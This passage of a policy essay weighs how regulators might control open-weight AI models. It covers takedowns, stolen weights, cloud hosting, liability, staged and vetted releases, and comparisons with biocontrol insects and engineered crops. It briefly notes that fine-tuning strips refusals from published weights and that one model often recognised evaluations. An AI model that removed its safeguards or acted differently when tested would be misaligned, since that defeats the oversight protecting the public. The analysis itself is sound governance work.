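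Warning people before a removal makes copying even easier. In May 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing image-generation models, announced under pressure from payment companies that it would ban models made to imitate real people. It gave uploaders a short notice period, and users organised to save the files. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found more than 5,000 of them on Hugging Face. A regulator that wants a host to take down a dangerous model should therefore approach the other large hosts at the same time and announce the removal afterwards.

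### Stolen weights

If someone stole the weights of Fable 5, Anthropic could still shut down its own service, but that would only cut off its customers. The thief could keep running the model without the classifiers and train away its refusals, as anyone can with published weights.

The law helps more against stolen weights than against published ones. The thief has committed a crime, and the owner can ask hosts to delete the files, as Meta did with LLaMA. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy the model and pass it on, so a host that offers it does not infringe copyright. A regulator would need a separate legal power to make the host remove it.

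A foreign intelligence service or criminal group that stole a closed model's weights would probably keep them secret. The regulator would then have no host to ask to remove them and might never learn of the theft. The power to suspend a closed model is therefore only as effective as the developer's security. A regulator that relies on this power has good reason to inspect how the developer stores the weights, who can access them and whether anyone would notice them being copied out.

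### Hosting sites and cloud companies

A regulator can most easily act against the sites where people download models. A US order to remove a model would bind Hugging Face and GitHub, which are American companies. Removal would deter casual wrongdoers and keep many businesses from adopting the model by accident. The sites could also automatically block new uploads of identical files, but a small change to the weights defeats this matching, so they would need people to look for modified versions. Foreign sites such as China's ModelScope could keep offering the model, and the order would not affect anyone who already had it.

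Cloud companies matter because the largest models need expensive hardware that most people rent. Some offer open-weight models as a ready-made service. They choose the model, so they know what they are running, and they can remove it, filter requests and keep records much as a closed developer can. These services account for a large share of ordinary use. Graylin and Rosenwasser put Chinese open-weight models at roughly 61% of usage among the top models in 2026 on OpenRouter, a platform that passes customers' requests to many models. Stout, who opposes export controls on open models, thinks firms providing access are often best placed to act.

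A cloud company knows much less about how its machines are used when it rents them out bare and customers install their own software. It could require customers to identify themselves and could investigate suspicious activity, but looking inside every rented machine would remove the privacy that hospitals and banks pay for. An attacker can also use a foreign cloud, a stolen account or privately owned hardware, and smaller models do not need a data centre.

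In 2025 the White House considered an executive order allowing American companies to host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026). Few companies could honestly guarantee the security of any large model, so such a rule might in effect ban hosting. It would most affect the companies a regulator can see, and their customers might start running the weights themselves, with no host to monitor them.

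The Cloud Security Act, a much less demanding bill from June 2026, would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department, as IANS reported in *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026). Its sponsors mainly want to stop China from renting the advanced chips it cannot buy. The reports could still help uncover dangerous use of published weights, but only on American clouds and only if the company notices it.

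### Business users

A regulator could also forbid companies to use a particular model. Most would obey, because their auditors, insurers and customers would find out if they didn't, and a ban on government purchases would be even easier to enforce. But many companies do not know which models they use. A joint report in November from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China found that Chinese open-weight models are already common in the US economy and that much of this use is hard to track. Somebody can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into another product without saying where it came from.

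The committees compare this with telecommunications equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which Congress eventually funded a $5 billion programme to remove. Officials could find each device, but the report warns that finding the descendants of a model is much harder and that replacing one can take months. The developer of a hosted model can cut off access centrally, so officials don't have to find each product that uses it. When Anthropic switched off Fable 5, every product that depended on it lost access at once, including those whose makers had forgotten they used it.

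A ban on business use would reduce accidents and the risk of depending on a foreign supplier, but it would do little about crime. The committees describe attacks on several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October 2026, in which the attacker reportedly used an open-source hacking tool with a DeepSeek model. An existing ban on South Korean companies using DeepSeek would not have protected the banks.

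### Liability and prosecution

Courts can make developers pay for harm after release, and the prospect of paying can make developers more careful beforehand. According to Graylin and Rosenwasser, the United States has no federal statute on developers' liability for AI harm, so the law is emerging through lawsuits and state laws. Florida, for example, has sued OpenAI over an allegedly defective product. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators want to give AI companies a legal duty of care.

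The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive treats AI systems as products and holds developers strictly liable as manufacturers, so a victim need not prove carelessness. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law. The directive does not cover free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so a volunteer who posts an altered model may not be liable under it.

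With open weights, victims may struggle to show who caused the harm. Suppose a developer publishes a model, a second group removes its safeguards, a third builds a hacking tool around it and a criminal uses the tool against a hospital. The hospital would first have to identify the model. The developer could then blame the people who changed it, who may be anonymous or have no money. A hosted model leaves records that can help show what happened, and usually one solvent company controls both the model and its safeguards.

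Liability also deters too little in the worst cases, because a developer cannot pay more than it owns. A company worth $50 million has as much to lose from a $50 million disaster as from a $1 billion one. An American court may also order a foreign developer to pay but be unable to enforce the order. One advantage of damages over a licence is that the threat remains after the developer has its permission. If the developer learns of a danger after publication and keeps quiet, a court can hold the silence against it.

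Prosecution targets whoever misuses the model and leaves honest users alone. Many of the worst uses need no new law, since hacking and fraud are crimes whatever tools the criminal uses. Prosecution applies equally to someone with a private copy, but the police first have to identify that person, who may have left no records of using the model. If the suspect is abroad, they also need another government's help. Prosecution usually comes after the attack. It may deter an ordinary fraudster but is unlikely to deter a state's own hackers or someone who expects to die.

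### Whether a ban would still work

Mark MacCarthy, a technology-policy scholar at Georgetown University, thinks these partial controls are enough to enforce a ban. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026), he wants the government to test open and closed models alike and to outlaw those that fail. He argues that people would have to get an outlawed model from a platform like Hugging Face or run it on a cloud from a company like Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which are subject to US law. The model would still circulate illegally, but ordinary companies and users would not want to use it. He adds that governments also ban guns, copyright infringement and child sexual abuse material, although some people break those laws.

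He quotes the opposite view from the AI reporter Tony Peng, who says that published weights spread around the world in minutes, so a US ban would stop legitimate companies and researchers but not criminals abroad, who would just download the file. Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* also describes a ban on downloadable weights as nearly impossible to enforce. An article in Just Security makes the related objection that export controls on open models would force developers to check who their users are but do little about misuse at home.

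MacCarthy is right that a ban can work without being perfect. Most people would not bother to look for a forbidden model, and some would-be criminals are lazy or incompetent. But each gun or abusive image in his examples does harm separately, so a law that removes most of them prevents most of the harm. With an AI model that could help someone attack a power grid, one skilled group with one copy may be enough to cause the harm, and such a group is also the least likely to depend on Hugging Face.

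Banning a published model is therefore worthwhile only if the ban would prevent more harm than the benefit it would end. Let B and H now stand for the benefit and the harm that the model would still cause if nobody acted. Suppose a ban would end 90% of the benefit, because honest users obey, but only 20% of the harm. The ban is then worthwhile if 0.2H is greater than 0.9B, so H must be more than 4.5 times B. That might be true of a model that could cause a catastrophe. It probably would not be true of one that mainly helps petty fraudsters, and the government would do better to prosecute the fraudsters.

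The percentages would change with the type of harm. If the main danger is that companies will connect an unreliable model to their payment systems, a ban obeyed mainly by law-abiding people would still reach those companies and could end most of the harm.

MacCarthy accepts that foreign hosts and customers are the real gap, and he proposes cooperation, especially with China. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) makes this more plausible. It reported in July that Beijing was considering export restrictions on Chinese AI technology, including open weights. If adopted, the restrictions would limit only later releases.

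### What makes a developer comply

A developer will usually obey a regulator if disobedience would cost it more. Let q be the chance that the regulator detects a violation, F the fine, V the value of the permission that the developer would lose and c the cost of complying. A developer that cares only about money complies when

q(F + V) > c

Suppose q is 0.5, the fine is $1 million and compliance costs $50 million. If the developer would also lose a permission worth $1 billion, disobeying has an expected cost of 0.5 × $1,001 million, or $500.5 million, so the developer complies. Without the permission at stake, disobeying has an expected cost of $0.5 million, which is $49.5 million less than complying, so the developer disobeys. The fine would then have to exceed $100 million to make complying less expensive.

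A regulator with continuing oversight can threaten to take away V, the value of the permission to the developer, for as long as the developer wants to run the service. Under a one-time release permission, V falls sharply on the day of publication. Deterrence also depends on detection. If the regulator would catch only one violation in 20, even the threat of losing a $1 billion permission is barely enough to deter a violation, since the expected cost to the developer is then $50.05 million.

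Anthropic's behaviour in June fits this condition. It refused a request that had no legal force, then obeyed a legal order the same evening, although it thought the order was wrong. The government could easily see whether the models were running, so q was close to 1. Investors had recently valued the company at $965 billion and it had filed to go public, so it had a lot to lose from open defiance.

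A regulator can restore part of V through the developer's next model. Suppose the developer in the example has published its weights but wants permission for another model worth $400 million, and disobeying would raise the chance of refusal by 20 percentage points. That puts $80 million at stake. With the fine, the expected cost of disobeying is $40.5 million, which is still too little to make the developer comply. If it would also owe an average of $40 million more in damages, the expected cost rises to $60.5 million and the developer complies.

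The US government has already shown that it can influence the release of a company's next model. Around the time Fable 5 returned, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 organisations that the White House had approved, according to the law firm Steptoe. OpenAI complied but objected to making such a process the long-term default. The administration's framework for testing new models is voluntary, but MacCarthy doubts that companies feel free to refuse, because the government could respond with export controls. The framework also states that nothing in it restricts open models after release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026).

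This leverage is much weaker over a developer that doesn't need the government's approval. A source told Axios that China does not care about the US government's good graces. Z.ai, which the House committees call by its older name, Zhipu, is already on the Entity List. This is the US list of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods. The listing did not stop Z.ai from publishing GLM-5.3, and Washington can no longer threaten to list it. A volunteer group with no plans for another model would have even less to lose.

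Control over access to the American market could still give the US government some leverage. In *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026), MacCarthy argues for mandatory safety tests of both Chinese and other models, and elsewhere he wants to require compliance with US safety rules for market entry. Free downloads bring a developer little direct income, so losing them may not hurt much. But the House committees note that some Chinese developers now require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and a US regulator could cut off the income from those agreements. China's own regulator has far more power over these companies. According to Graylin and Rosenwasser, it reviews models before they reach the public and can fine, suspend or blacklist a provider.

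Whichever regulator has leverage over the developer should use it to demand things the developer can do. The developer can delete its download page, warn users, publish a safer version and share what it knows about the dangerous one. It can also help hosting sites recognise the old files and help investigators work out whether a model used in an attack was derived from its own. But it cannot repair copies that other people hold. Microsoft wanted to withdraw WizardLM-2 within hours of publishing it, and a fine, however large, would not have helped it find the copies.

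## Other releases that cannot be undone: biological control agents and engineered crops

Agricultural regulators already permit releases that nobody can fully undo. An insect imported to eat a weed breeds and spreads on its own, and pollen from an engineered crop can carry new genes into a neighbour's field. Past releases show how often regulators wrongly approve one, and laws differ widely in how much control regulators keep afterwards.

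### Testing an insect before release

Classical biological control means importing a natural enemy, usually an insect, to attack an invasive weed or pest. If it works, the enemy spreads unaided and controls the weed or pest for decades at little further cost. This spread also makes a mistake hard to correct, because nobody can collect the insects if they start eating native plants or crops.

Researchers therefore keep the insect in quarantine and offer it other plants. They cannot test every species, so they begin with the weed's closest relatives and work outward, because two plants are less likely to share an insect or a disease the more distantly related they are. *A Practical Guide for Harnessing Phylogenomics in Biocontrol* explains that researchers originally picked plants from the same genus, then the same tribe, subfamily and family. Many now use evolutionary trees and count the splits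 between the weed and each test plant. The weed's nearest relatives score zero, the next group scores one, and so on.

Before releasing a stem-boring weevil against parthenium, an invasive weed in the daisy family, Australian researchers assessed 68 other plant species. South African researchers tested 38 species from the daisy family and 13 varieties of sunflower, and Ethiopian researchers tested 31 species. According to the *Correction* to a study by Weyl and colleagues, regulators in every country that released the weevil first reviewed a risk assessment.

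A list of test plants based on ancestry could miss a distant relative at risk. *Feeding intensity of insect herbivores* found that plants' chemistry was a better predictor than their ancestry of what one weed-eating insect would feed on. Tests can also overstate the danger of an agent. *Eriophyid Mites in Classical Biological Control of Weeds* describes a mite that Australia released against St John's wort even though it could develop on other plants in tests. In the field, the mite survived on a native relative but had a negligible effect on the plant's growth and reproduction, so a stricter regulator would have been wrong to refuse the release.

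The researchers who want the release usually supply the evidence, and a government agency decides whether to allow it. In the United States the agency is the Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS), part of the Department of Agriculture. In New Zealand it is the Environmental Protection Authority.

### The record of weed control agents

Suckling and Sforza (2014), in *What Magnitude Are Observed Non-Target Impacts from Weed Biocontrol?*, counted 512 agents released against weeds up to May 2012. For 469, they found no record of harm to other plants. Another 33 had done minimal harm and six minor harm, such as feeding damage from which the plants recovered. Only four (0.8%), all insects, had reduced populations of plants they were not meant to attack. Researchers had released far fewer plant diseases, and there was no evidence that any had harmed other plants.

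One of the four is the weevil *Rhinocyllus conicus*, released in the United States in 1969 to eat the seeds of invasive thistles. It also attacked native thistles, and at least one species, *Cirsium canescens*, declined locally. Native flies that depend on thistle seeds declined too. Tests before the release had correctly shown that the weevil was safe for crops. Suckling and Sforza consider the damage to native thistles predictable, but officials in the 1960s cared much more about rangeland and crops than about wild thistles. Suckling and Sforza believe a regulator today would refuse the release.

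The cactus moth *Cactoblastis cactorum* shows how one country's decision can affect another. After the moth had been very successful against invasive cacti in Australia, people introduced it in the 1950s to Caribbean islands, where they regarded even some native cacti as weeds. It later reached Florida, where it threatens a rare cactus with extinction, and it could attack many of the roughly 87 native cactus species at risk in North America. Similarly, if one country permits a developer to publish a model's weights, they can spread to other countries.

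The 0.8% figure is probably too low an estimate of how often a release goes wrong, because it includes agents that died out before they could do good or harm. In New Zealand, about 36% of weed control agents failed to establish. If the same share failed worldwide, about 328 of the 512 agents survived, and the four harmful ones would be 1.2% of those.

Some harmful agents may be missing from the record because most programmes have no studies of what happened after release. Suckling and Sforza acknowledge this but think people would probably have noticed a serious decline in a plant population. That is more convincing for a conspicuous cactus in Florida than for an obscure plant in one of the poorer of the 75 countries that released agents in the twentieth century. If people noticed only half of the harmful agents, the true number would be eight, or 2.4% of those that survived. If they noticed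 a quarter, it would be 16, or 4.9%. Nobody knows the right fraction, so the record supports the view that serious harm is uncommon but not the precise figure of 0.8%.

The deliberate releases that caused moderate or major harm all took place between the 1950s and 1988. Better testing may have prevented later mistakes, and Suckling and Sforza give good reasons to think it has. But it may also be too early to see harm from newer agents.

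Refusing to release an agent also does harm, because the weeds continue to spread. Suckling and Sforza cite an estimate that the major US programmes of the twentieth century brought net benefits of more than $180 million a year. A minority of the agents produced these gains. In New Zealand, only 24% of agents clearly helped control their target weed.

The record also leaves out agents released against insects and other animal pests, which have a worse reputation. The best-known failure is the cane toad, which Australia released in Queensland in 1935 to eat beetles damaging sugar cane. The toads did little to control the beetles, but they poisoned native predators that tried to eat them. Officials banned further releases while they studied the toads' diet, then lifted the ban in 1936. By 2009 the toads had reached Western Australia. *Classical Biological Control of Invasive Legacy Crop Pests*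 notes that tests of which other species an agent will attack became routine first in weed control. Researchers developed them later for agents used against insect pests, after some of those agents had harmed native insects.

Regulators who discover a problem after a release can withdraw permission for further spread, but they cannot recall what has already been released. In the United States, beetles released to control saltcedar, an invasive shrub, destroyed vegetation in which an endangered bird, the southwestern willow flycatcher, nests. The government imposed a moratorium on moving the beetles between states, which stopped people from spreading them further, but the beetles could still spread by flying.

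### New Zealand's two kinds of release

New Zealand's *Hazardous Substances and New Organisms Act 1996* offers two kinds of release approval. For full release, the Authority must refuse an organism that is likely to significantly displace native species in their natural habitat, damage natural habitats or harm human health. Otherwise, it considers how easily an unwanted population could be eradicated and may approve the organism if the benefits outweigh the harms. It may also refuse if it has too little information.

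A full release "must be granted without controls". Once the Authority has approved the organism, others of the same kind no longer count as new organisms, so anyone may release them. The person who carries out the release must normally tell the Authority within a month, and an unused approval lapses after five years unless the Authority extends it. The Act lets the Authority reassess several kinds of approval when significant new information appears, but not approvals for full release. Other laws on biosecurity and conservation can still restrict the organism, but the Authority has no further control over it under the Act.

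Full release was the only kind until 2003, when Parliament added conditional release. The Authority can now limit where and why people use an organism, require monitoring, records and an emergency plan, and restrict who may hold an approval. A conditional approval normally expires after five years unless it sets another date. The holder must then dispose of the organism unless the Authority has granted another approval, which may be for full release. The Authority can reassess a conditional release if it learns of new dangers, and it owes no compensation for losses if it tightens the controls.

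The Authority can change a condition only if the change makes it serve its purpose better or if the condition itself provided for a review. The Authority can also suspend the use of a dangerous chemical during a reassessment, but the section of the Act that allows this does not mention organisms.

A duty to dispose of a released organism is useful only if someone can find the organism. When New Zealand's government introduced conditional release in 2003, an explanation published by Scoop gave the example of carrots engineered as bait to make possums infertile. The regulator could forbid growers to let the carrots flower, so that no pollen reached other farms. It could also allow the release of only one sex of an organism. Both conditions stop the organism from reproducing, which makes it possible to end the release later.

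The first organism to receive a conditional approval, in 2005, was *Microctonus aethiopoides*, a parasitic wasp that attacks the clover root weevil. An approval can expire on a set date, but wasps breeding across the countryside will remain and are hard to retrieve. Monitoring would still show whether the wasps attacked other insects, which could help the regulator judge the next application. However, *A life sentence or parole* reports that applicants worried about expensive conditions.

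The Act also allows contained field tests of organisms that might escape control. A trial counts as a field test only if researchers could, when it ends, retrieve or destroy the organism and any material from which it could reproduce. Hosting a model while keeping its weights secure meets a similar standard.

New Zealand may soon change these rules. On 11 May 2026, the government introduced a bill to amend the Act. The bill had its first reading three days later and then went to a select committee, according to Enviliance's *NZ Government Releases Bill for Major Amendments*. A separate *Gene Technology Bill* (2026), which had reached its second reading, would make it easier to use engineered organisms outside the laboratory. Steele, a reporter for the broadcaster RNZ, wrote that disagreement between the parties was delaying that bill.

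### How American law let go of an engineered crop

The US regulator APHIS lost its authority over Roundup Ready alfalfa, a crop it could still have controlled in practice. Monsanto and Forage Genetics had engineered the alfalfa to survive the weedkiller glyphosate, using a bacterium that APHIS classified as a plant pest, meaning an organism that injures or causes disease in plants. APHIS therefore presumed that the alfalfa was a plant pest too, and farmers could plant it only with the agency's consent.

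The companies asked APHIS in 2004 to end this control. In June 2005 the agency concluded that the alfalfa was no more likely to injure other plants than ordinary alfalfa, and removed all restrictions. Farmers and environmental groups sued, fearing that the alfalfa would cross-pollinate with conventional and organic crops and that heavier use of glyphosate would produce resistant weeds. APHIS later predicted that glyphosate use on alfalfa would rise from less than half a million pounds a year to more than 24 million.

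In 2007 a court cancelled the 2005 decision and banned further planting until APHIS had studied the environmental effects. The Supreme Court ruled in 2010 that the ban was too broad. It noted that APHIS might reduce the danger by limiting where farmers grew the crop or requiring a minimum distance from conventional alfalfa. Such conditions were practical because alfalfa stays where farmers plant it and inspectors can find the fields.

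APHIS finished its study in December 2010 and found that continued regulation would be best for the environment. A month later it removed the restrictions again because it believed the law gave it no choice. The Ninth Circuit agreed in *Center for Food Safety v. Vilsack* (2013). It said that cross-pollination and heavier spraying might well do harm but were not the kind of injury to plants that makes something a plant pest. Once APHIS had found that the alfalfa was not a plant pest, it had no authority to restrict it, even partially. The court left it to Congress to change the law.

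The US Environmental Protection Agency kept some control over how farmers used the crop, because it sets the conditions for spraying glyphosate and must review its approval of the herbicide every 15 years. It can therefore reduce the harm from spraying without any power over the alfalfa itself, much as a government might regulate the cloud computers that run a published model. APHIS has a separate power to restrict noxious weeds, but nobody had asked it to apply that power to the alfalfa.

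In 2020 APHIS replaced its rules, which dated from 1987, with new ones that exempted some plants that conventional breeding could also have produced. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2024) set the new rules aside, and the agency went back to the old ones. A developer can again ask APHIS to find that its crop is not a plant pest. If the agency agrees, its authority over the crop ends, as it did for the alfalfa.

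### Europe's ten-year consents

The European Union made a different choice for similar crops. Its *Directive 2001/18/EC* (2001) requires a company to get consent before putting a genetically modified organism on the market. The company must monitor the organism's effects, and the first consent lasts at most ten years. To renew it, the company submits the monitoring results, and regulators can consider any new evidence. According to UNEP, the United Nations' environment programme, a member state can also provisionally restrict or ban an approved organism that it considers a risk to health or the environment. Since 2015, member states have been able to ask that a consent exclude their territory from cultivation.

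When a consent expires, the company can no longer sell the seed, which matters if farmers buy new seed every year. Expiry does not remove genes that have already spread to other plants. The company wants to keep its market, so it also has a reason to monitor honestly and satisfy regulators. A developer that gives away a model's weights has less to lose if its licence is not renewed.

The EU has loosened these rules for plants made with newer gene-editing methods. Council of the EU (2026) published the final text of a regulation that divides these plants into two categories. Category 1 covers plants with changes that could also occur naturally or through conventional breeding. A national authority has 30 working days to prepare a report on whether a plant qualifies, and other member states and the European Commission have 20 days to object. If the plant qualifies, it and its offspring are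 exempt from the rules on genetically modified organisms, although the seed must still carry a label. The exemption ends if further modifications bring the plants back under those rules.

Category 2 covers the other edited plants, which still need a risk assessment and consent, but a company can avoid monitoring if it shows that monitoring is unnecessary. The first consent still lasts no more than ten years. Once renewed, it has no end date unless regulators set one because the risk assessment or experience with the plant justifies it. The first consent therefore serves as a trial period that gives the regulator up to ten years of experience with the plant.

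According to Brunton's *EU approves New Genomic Techniques for plants* (2026), the regulation entered into force on 16 July 2026, with two years to prepare for its use. A further proposal would remove the time limit on consents for engineered micro-organisms. Applied Microbiology International, a scientific society, notes that this would also end the renewals at which regulators consider new evidence, although they could still act against a micro-organism under other provisions.

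A single decision is defensible for Category 1 plants because, if ordinary breeding could produce the same plant, approving the edited version adds little risk. The argument is weaker for Category 2 plants and micro-organisms, because their similarity to something people already use is less certain. Consent with no time limit also removes a regular occasion to check whether the original judgement was right.

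### How far the comparison with model weights goes

A small release of insects, seeds or model weights can become a large one without further help from the developer. Insects and plants reproduce by themselves, and although people have to copy a model, copying a file costs almost nothing. In each case, the regulator must make its most important decision before it has seen the organism or model in widespread use. The *Rhinocyllus* case also shows that good tests do not help if officials leave out a kind of harm. A regulator could test a model thoroughly for help with biological weapons and still miss its usefulness for fraud.

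The record of biological weed control is not a reason to expect that model releases will rarely go wrong. Researchers who test insects can compare their results with what hundreds of earlier agents did in the field. They know that caged insects often accept plants they would ignore outdoors, and which relatives of a weed are most at risk. AI evaluators have had a few years to develop their tests, while the models have kept changing, and nobody has decades of results for 512 comparable models.

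Released insects also rarely shift to new hosts, which is the change that matters most. Suckling and Sforza found no significant evidence that weed control agents had done so, and tests of the original insect therefore remain useful for its descendants. Tests of a published model can go out of date much sooner, because people can deliberately alter it. An attacker can also direct a model at a chosen target, which nobody does with a released insect.

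AI models can also spread much faster than organisms. Cane toads took more than 70 years to travel from Queensland to Western Australia, whereas people reposted WizardLM-2 within hours after Microsoft withdrew it. Slow spread gives a government time to protect places the organism has not reached, but it can also delay the discovery of harm.

The crop laws are a better guide than the insect record to what should happen after a release. Engineered plants could spread their genes in the same way in America and Europe, but APHIS lost its authority over a plant after one finding, while European regulators could demand monitoring and reconsider their consent. Legislators could likewise require an AI developer to report new dangers, and to stop offering a model's weights if its permission expired.

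## Permissions that fall between a single gate and a continuing licence

In Europe, the first consent for an engineered crop lasts up to ten years, so it falls between a final decision and a licence that lasts as long as the activity does. Legislators could make similar compromises for AI models. None would make publication reversible, but some would give the regulator more evidence beforehand and others more leverage afterwards.

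### A closed service first

A regulator could require a developer to run a model for a set time as a hosted service, which can still be shut down, before publishing the weights.

Meta has done something similar voluntarily. Its earlier models were open-weight, but Fortune (2026) described the first Muse Spark, launched in April 2026, as primarily an in-house tool. On 9 July, Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark 1.1* announced the next version, which outside developers could use through Meta's servers. Campbell's *Meta introduces Muse Code, its take on a coding agent* (2026) reported that version 1.2 arrived inside a programming tool on 5 August. Meta published the weights of 1.2 as Muse Spark Open 71 days later, on 15 October. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) describes the accompanying support for further training.

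A regulator would have wanted more from this trial. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says that the open version had extra safety training, so it was not quite the model customers had been using. Meta judged the model against its own framework and published some results with it, but had not yet published the full evaluation report. A legal version of this design should require the full report before the model's release, and a short second trial if the developer changes the model.

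A developer that starts with a closed model may also never release its weights. Constantin (2026), in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, reports that in early September Meta had not decided whether to publish the weights of version 1.3. Meta has kept a more advanced model, Muse Wonder, to itself. Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, reports that Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, said the company generally does not open its best technology for security and performance reasons. Meta is free to make that choice, but a regulator that required a closed trial would also affect universities and small companies that cannot afford to host a large model and would need a cloud company to run the trial for them.

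OpenAI used a different kind of staging in 2019 for GPT-2, which wrote unusually fluent text for its time. It published a small version in February, larger ones in May and August, and the largest in November. Nobody could reverse any of these steps, but people's use of the smaller versions gave some warning about the larger ones. Before the last step, OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then the delay was preventing little, because two computer science graduates had published their own model of the same size in August.

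A trial must last long enough for harm to come to light. Suppose victims take 30 days to report a fraud and investigators to connect it to the model. In a 71-day trial, only frauds that begin in the first 41 days would come to light before publication. The regulator should also set a minimum amount of use, since three months with hardly any customers would reveal little. But rival models limit how long it is worth waiting. The best open models are some four to eight months behind the best closed ones, so about three months seems reasonable for a model well ahead of other open models, and a shorter trial for one that is not.

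The regulator should decide before the trial which results would stop publication, or the developer will be able to argue that any result was acceptable. A jailbreak alone should not stop publication, because anyone with the weights can train away the refusals. How much help the model gives without refusals matters more. To test this, the provider could keep a sample of the requests that its filters blocked, and testers could put them to a version without filters or refusals. If that version gave serious help with an attack, and existing open models could not give the same help, the developer should not publish. The same should apply if investigators traced a serious crime to the service and found that other tools would not have been enough to commit it.

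Real use is also a useful check on models that recognise tests. According to Meta, the evaluation company Apollo Research found that the first Muse Spark recognised tests more often than any model it had examined before. But a hosted trial will underestimate planned crime, because a criminal who knows that the weights will be available in ten weeks has good reason to wait for a private copy. Once the weights are out, the regulator has no more power than if it had made a single decision.

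### Weights for vetted users

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel of the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, want developers to match access to risk. They think open release will remain appropriate for most models. Under their proposal, if a frontier model exceeds a safety threshold but would clearly benefit science, only researchers with verified credentials could download it. They compare this to the UK Biobank and the US database dbGaP, which give approved researchers access to people's genetic and health data and hold them to security standards. Others could use the model in a sandbox, a controlled environment where they can run experiments without getting the weights.

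Unlike public release, this arrangement gives the regulator a list of everyone who has a copy. The regulator can inspect their security, withdraw their access and order them to delete the file, so recall is possible in principle. In practice, the regulator has to trust them to comply, because they could secretly keep a copy.

The weak point is that a single leak turns restricted access into public release. If each holder has a 1% chance of leaking the weights in a year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak among N holders is

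1 − 0.99ᴺ

If each holder independently has a 1% chance of leaking a model, the chance of at least one leak is 9.6% with ten holders and 63% with 100. The 1% is only an illustration, but Meta's first LLaMA model leaked within weeks of going to approved users.

Whether the design is worthwhile can depend on the number of holders. In the earlier example, where a model has a 2% chance of being dangerous and would then cause a harm of 100, public release has an expected harm of 2 and an expected benefit of 0.98. If a leak did as much harm as public release, 100 holders would create an expected harm of about 1.27 in the first year, more than the expected benefit of public release. With ten holders, the expected harm would be about 0.19, and their research could easily be worth that much, particularly if it led to better defences.

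Developers can make leaks less likely by giving each holder a slightly different copy, so that investigators can tell whose copy got out. A careful thief might remove the differences, and identifying the leaker does not get the weights back. A sandbox avoids this problem by keeping the weights on the developer's servers, but it may not allow every kind of research, and someone has to pay to run it. Özcan and colleagues accept that these arrangements require continuing investment and monitoring.

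Vetting also excludes most of the people who benefit from open weights. A laboratory at a well-known university will probably get access, while a start-up or a hospital in a poor country may not. The regulator learns less about ordinary use as a result. Özcan and colleagues ask whether some models will eventually be too dangerous for any tier that includes downloads, which would leave most of the world without access to them.

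### Rules for classes of models

A regulator could set rules for classes of models, rather than judging each model separately, and revise them every few months. Developers could freely publish models below a certain level of ability. They would have to pass specified tests before publishing more capable models, and could not publish the most capable ones at all. Revised rules would apply only to later releases, since published models cannot be recalled.

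The regulator could raise or lower the boundaries. It might permit models with more biological skill if all companies that make DNA to order began to screen their customers. It might lower the boundary for hacking ability if someone wrote software that made existing models much better at hacking. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons has a scientific board that regularly reviews advances in chemistry, and Özcan and colleagues suggest building similar expertise into AI safety institutes.

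Closed models usually reach a given level of ability before open ones, so by the time an open model gets there, the regulator may have several months of records from similar closed models. Under this design, the regulator could wait to raise a boundary until hosted models at that level had been in wide use for six months without contributing to serious harm. Developers of open models would not each have to run their own trial, although the records would again miss criminals who were waiting for the weights.

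The classes are difficult to define. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, discuss SB 1047, a California bill that would have covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. In September 2024, the month the governor vetoed it, OpenAI introduced o1, a model that reasons before it answers and does better with more time. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many leading models at programming, although it almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold. A regulator that sorted models by training computation would have put o1-mini in too low a class.

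It would be better to sort models by what they can do in tests after being deliberately altered. But Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that if discovering a dangerous ability triggers regulation, developers have a reason not to look for one. The regulator would have to make the tests compulsory or run them itself.

Common classes would at least treat similar models alike. Özcan and colleagues report that Anthropic warned in 2025 that its closed model Opus 4 might carry a high risk of helping people make weapons of mass destruction. That same month, DeepSeek's R1, which anyone could download, scored higher on general benchmarks after an update. General benchmarks do not measure that kind of help, so this does not prove that R1 was as dangerous. A shared rule would have required the same tests of both models before publication.

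A mistake in a class rule affects every model the rule covers. If the regulator sets a boundary too high and developers publish eight models before the next review, it has wrongly permitted eight releases that cannot be undone. Setting the boundary too low would block eight useful models, but their developers could still publish them later. Each release also shifts the baseline for the next, so the regulator should keep an upper limit that does not depend on what other developers have published.

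### Safeguards that survive alteration

Another option is to permit publication only if the model has safeguards that people cannot easily remove. Ordinary refusals do not qualify. Özcan and colleagues note that even well-meaning users can weaken them by accident when they adapt a model.

Researchers have tried stronger methods. Some train a model so that later harmful training is less effective, and others try to erase particular knowledge from a finished model, which they call unlearning. A third approach encrypts parts of the weights so that only people with a key can modify them. Özcan and colleagues consider all three promising but immature.

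The best results for language models so far come from keeping dangerous material out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained models from scratch with and without text on hazardous biology. The filtered models knew much less about the subject but did about as well on unrelated tasks. The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on up to 300 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models with safeguards added after the main training.

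These results are encouraging but limited. The models had about 7 billion weights, while Muse Spark Open has 816 billion. The attempt to restore the knowledge also used far less than the million dollars of computing that OpenAI assumed an attacker might spend on gpt-oss. And filtering does nothing about information that users supply.

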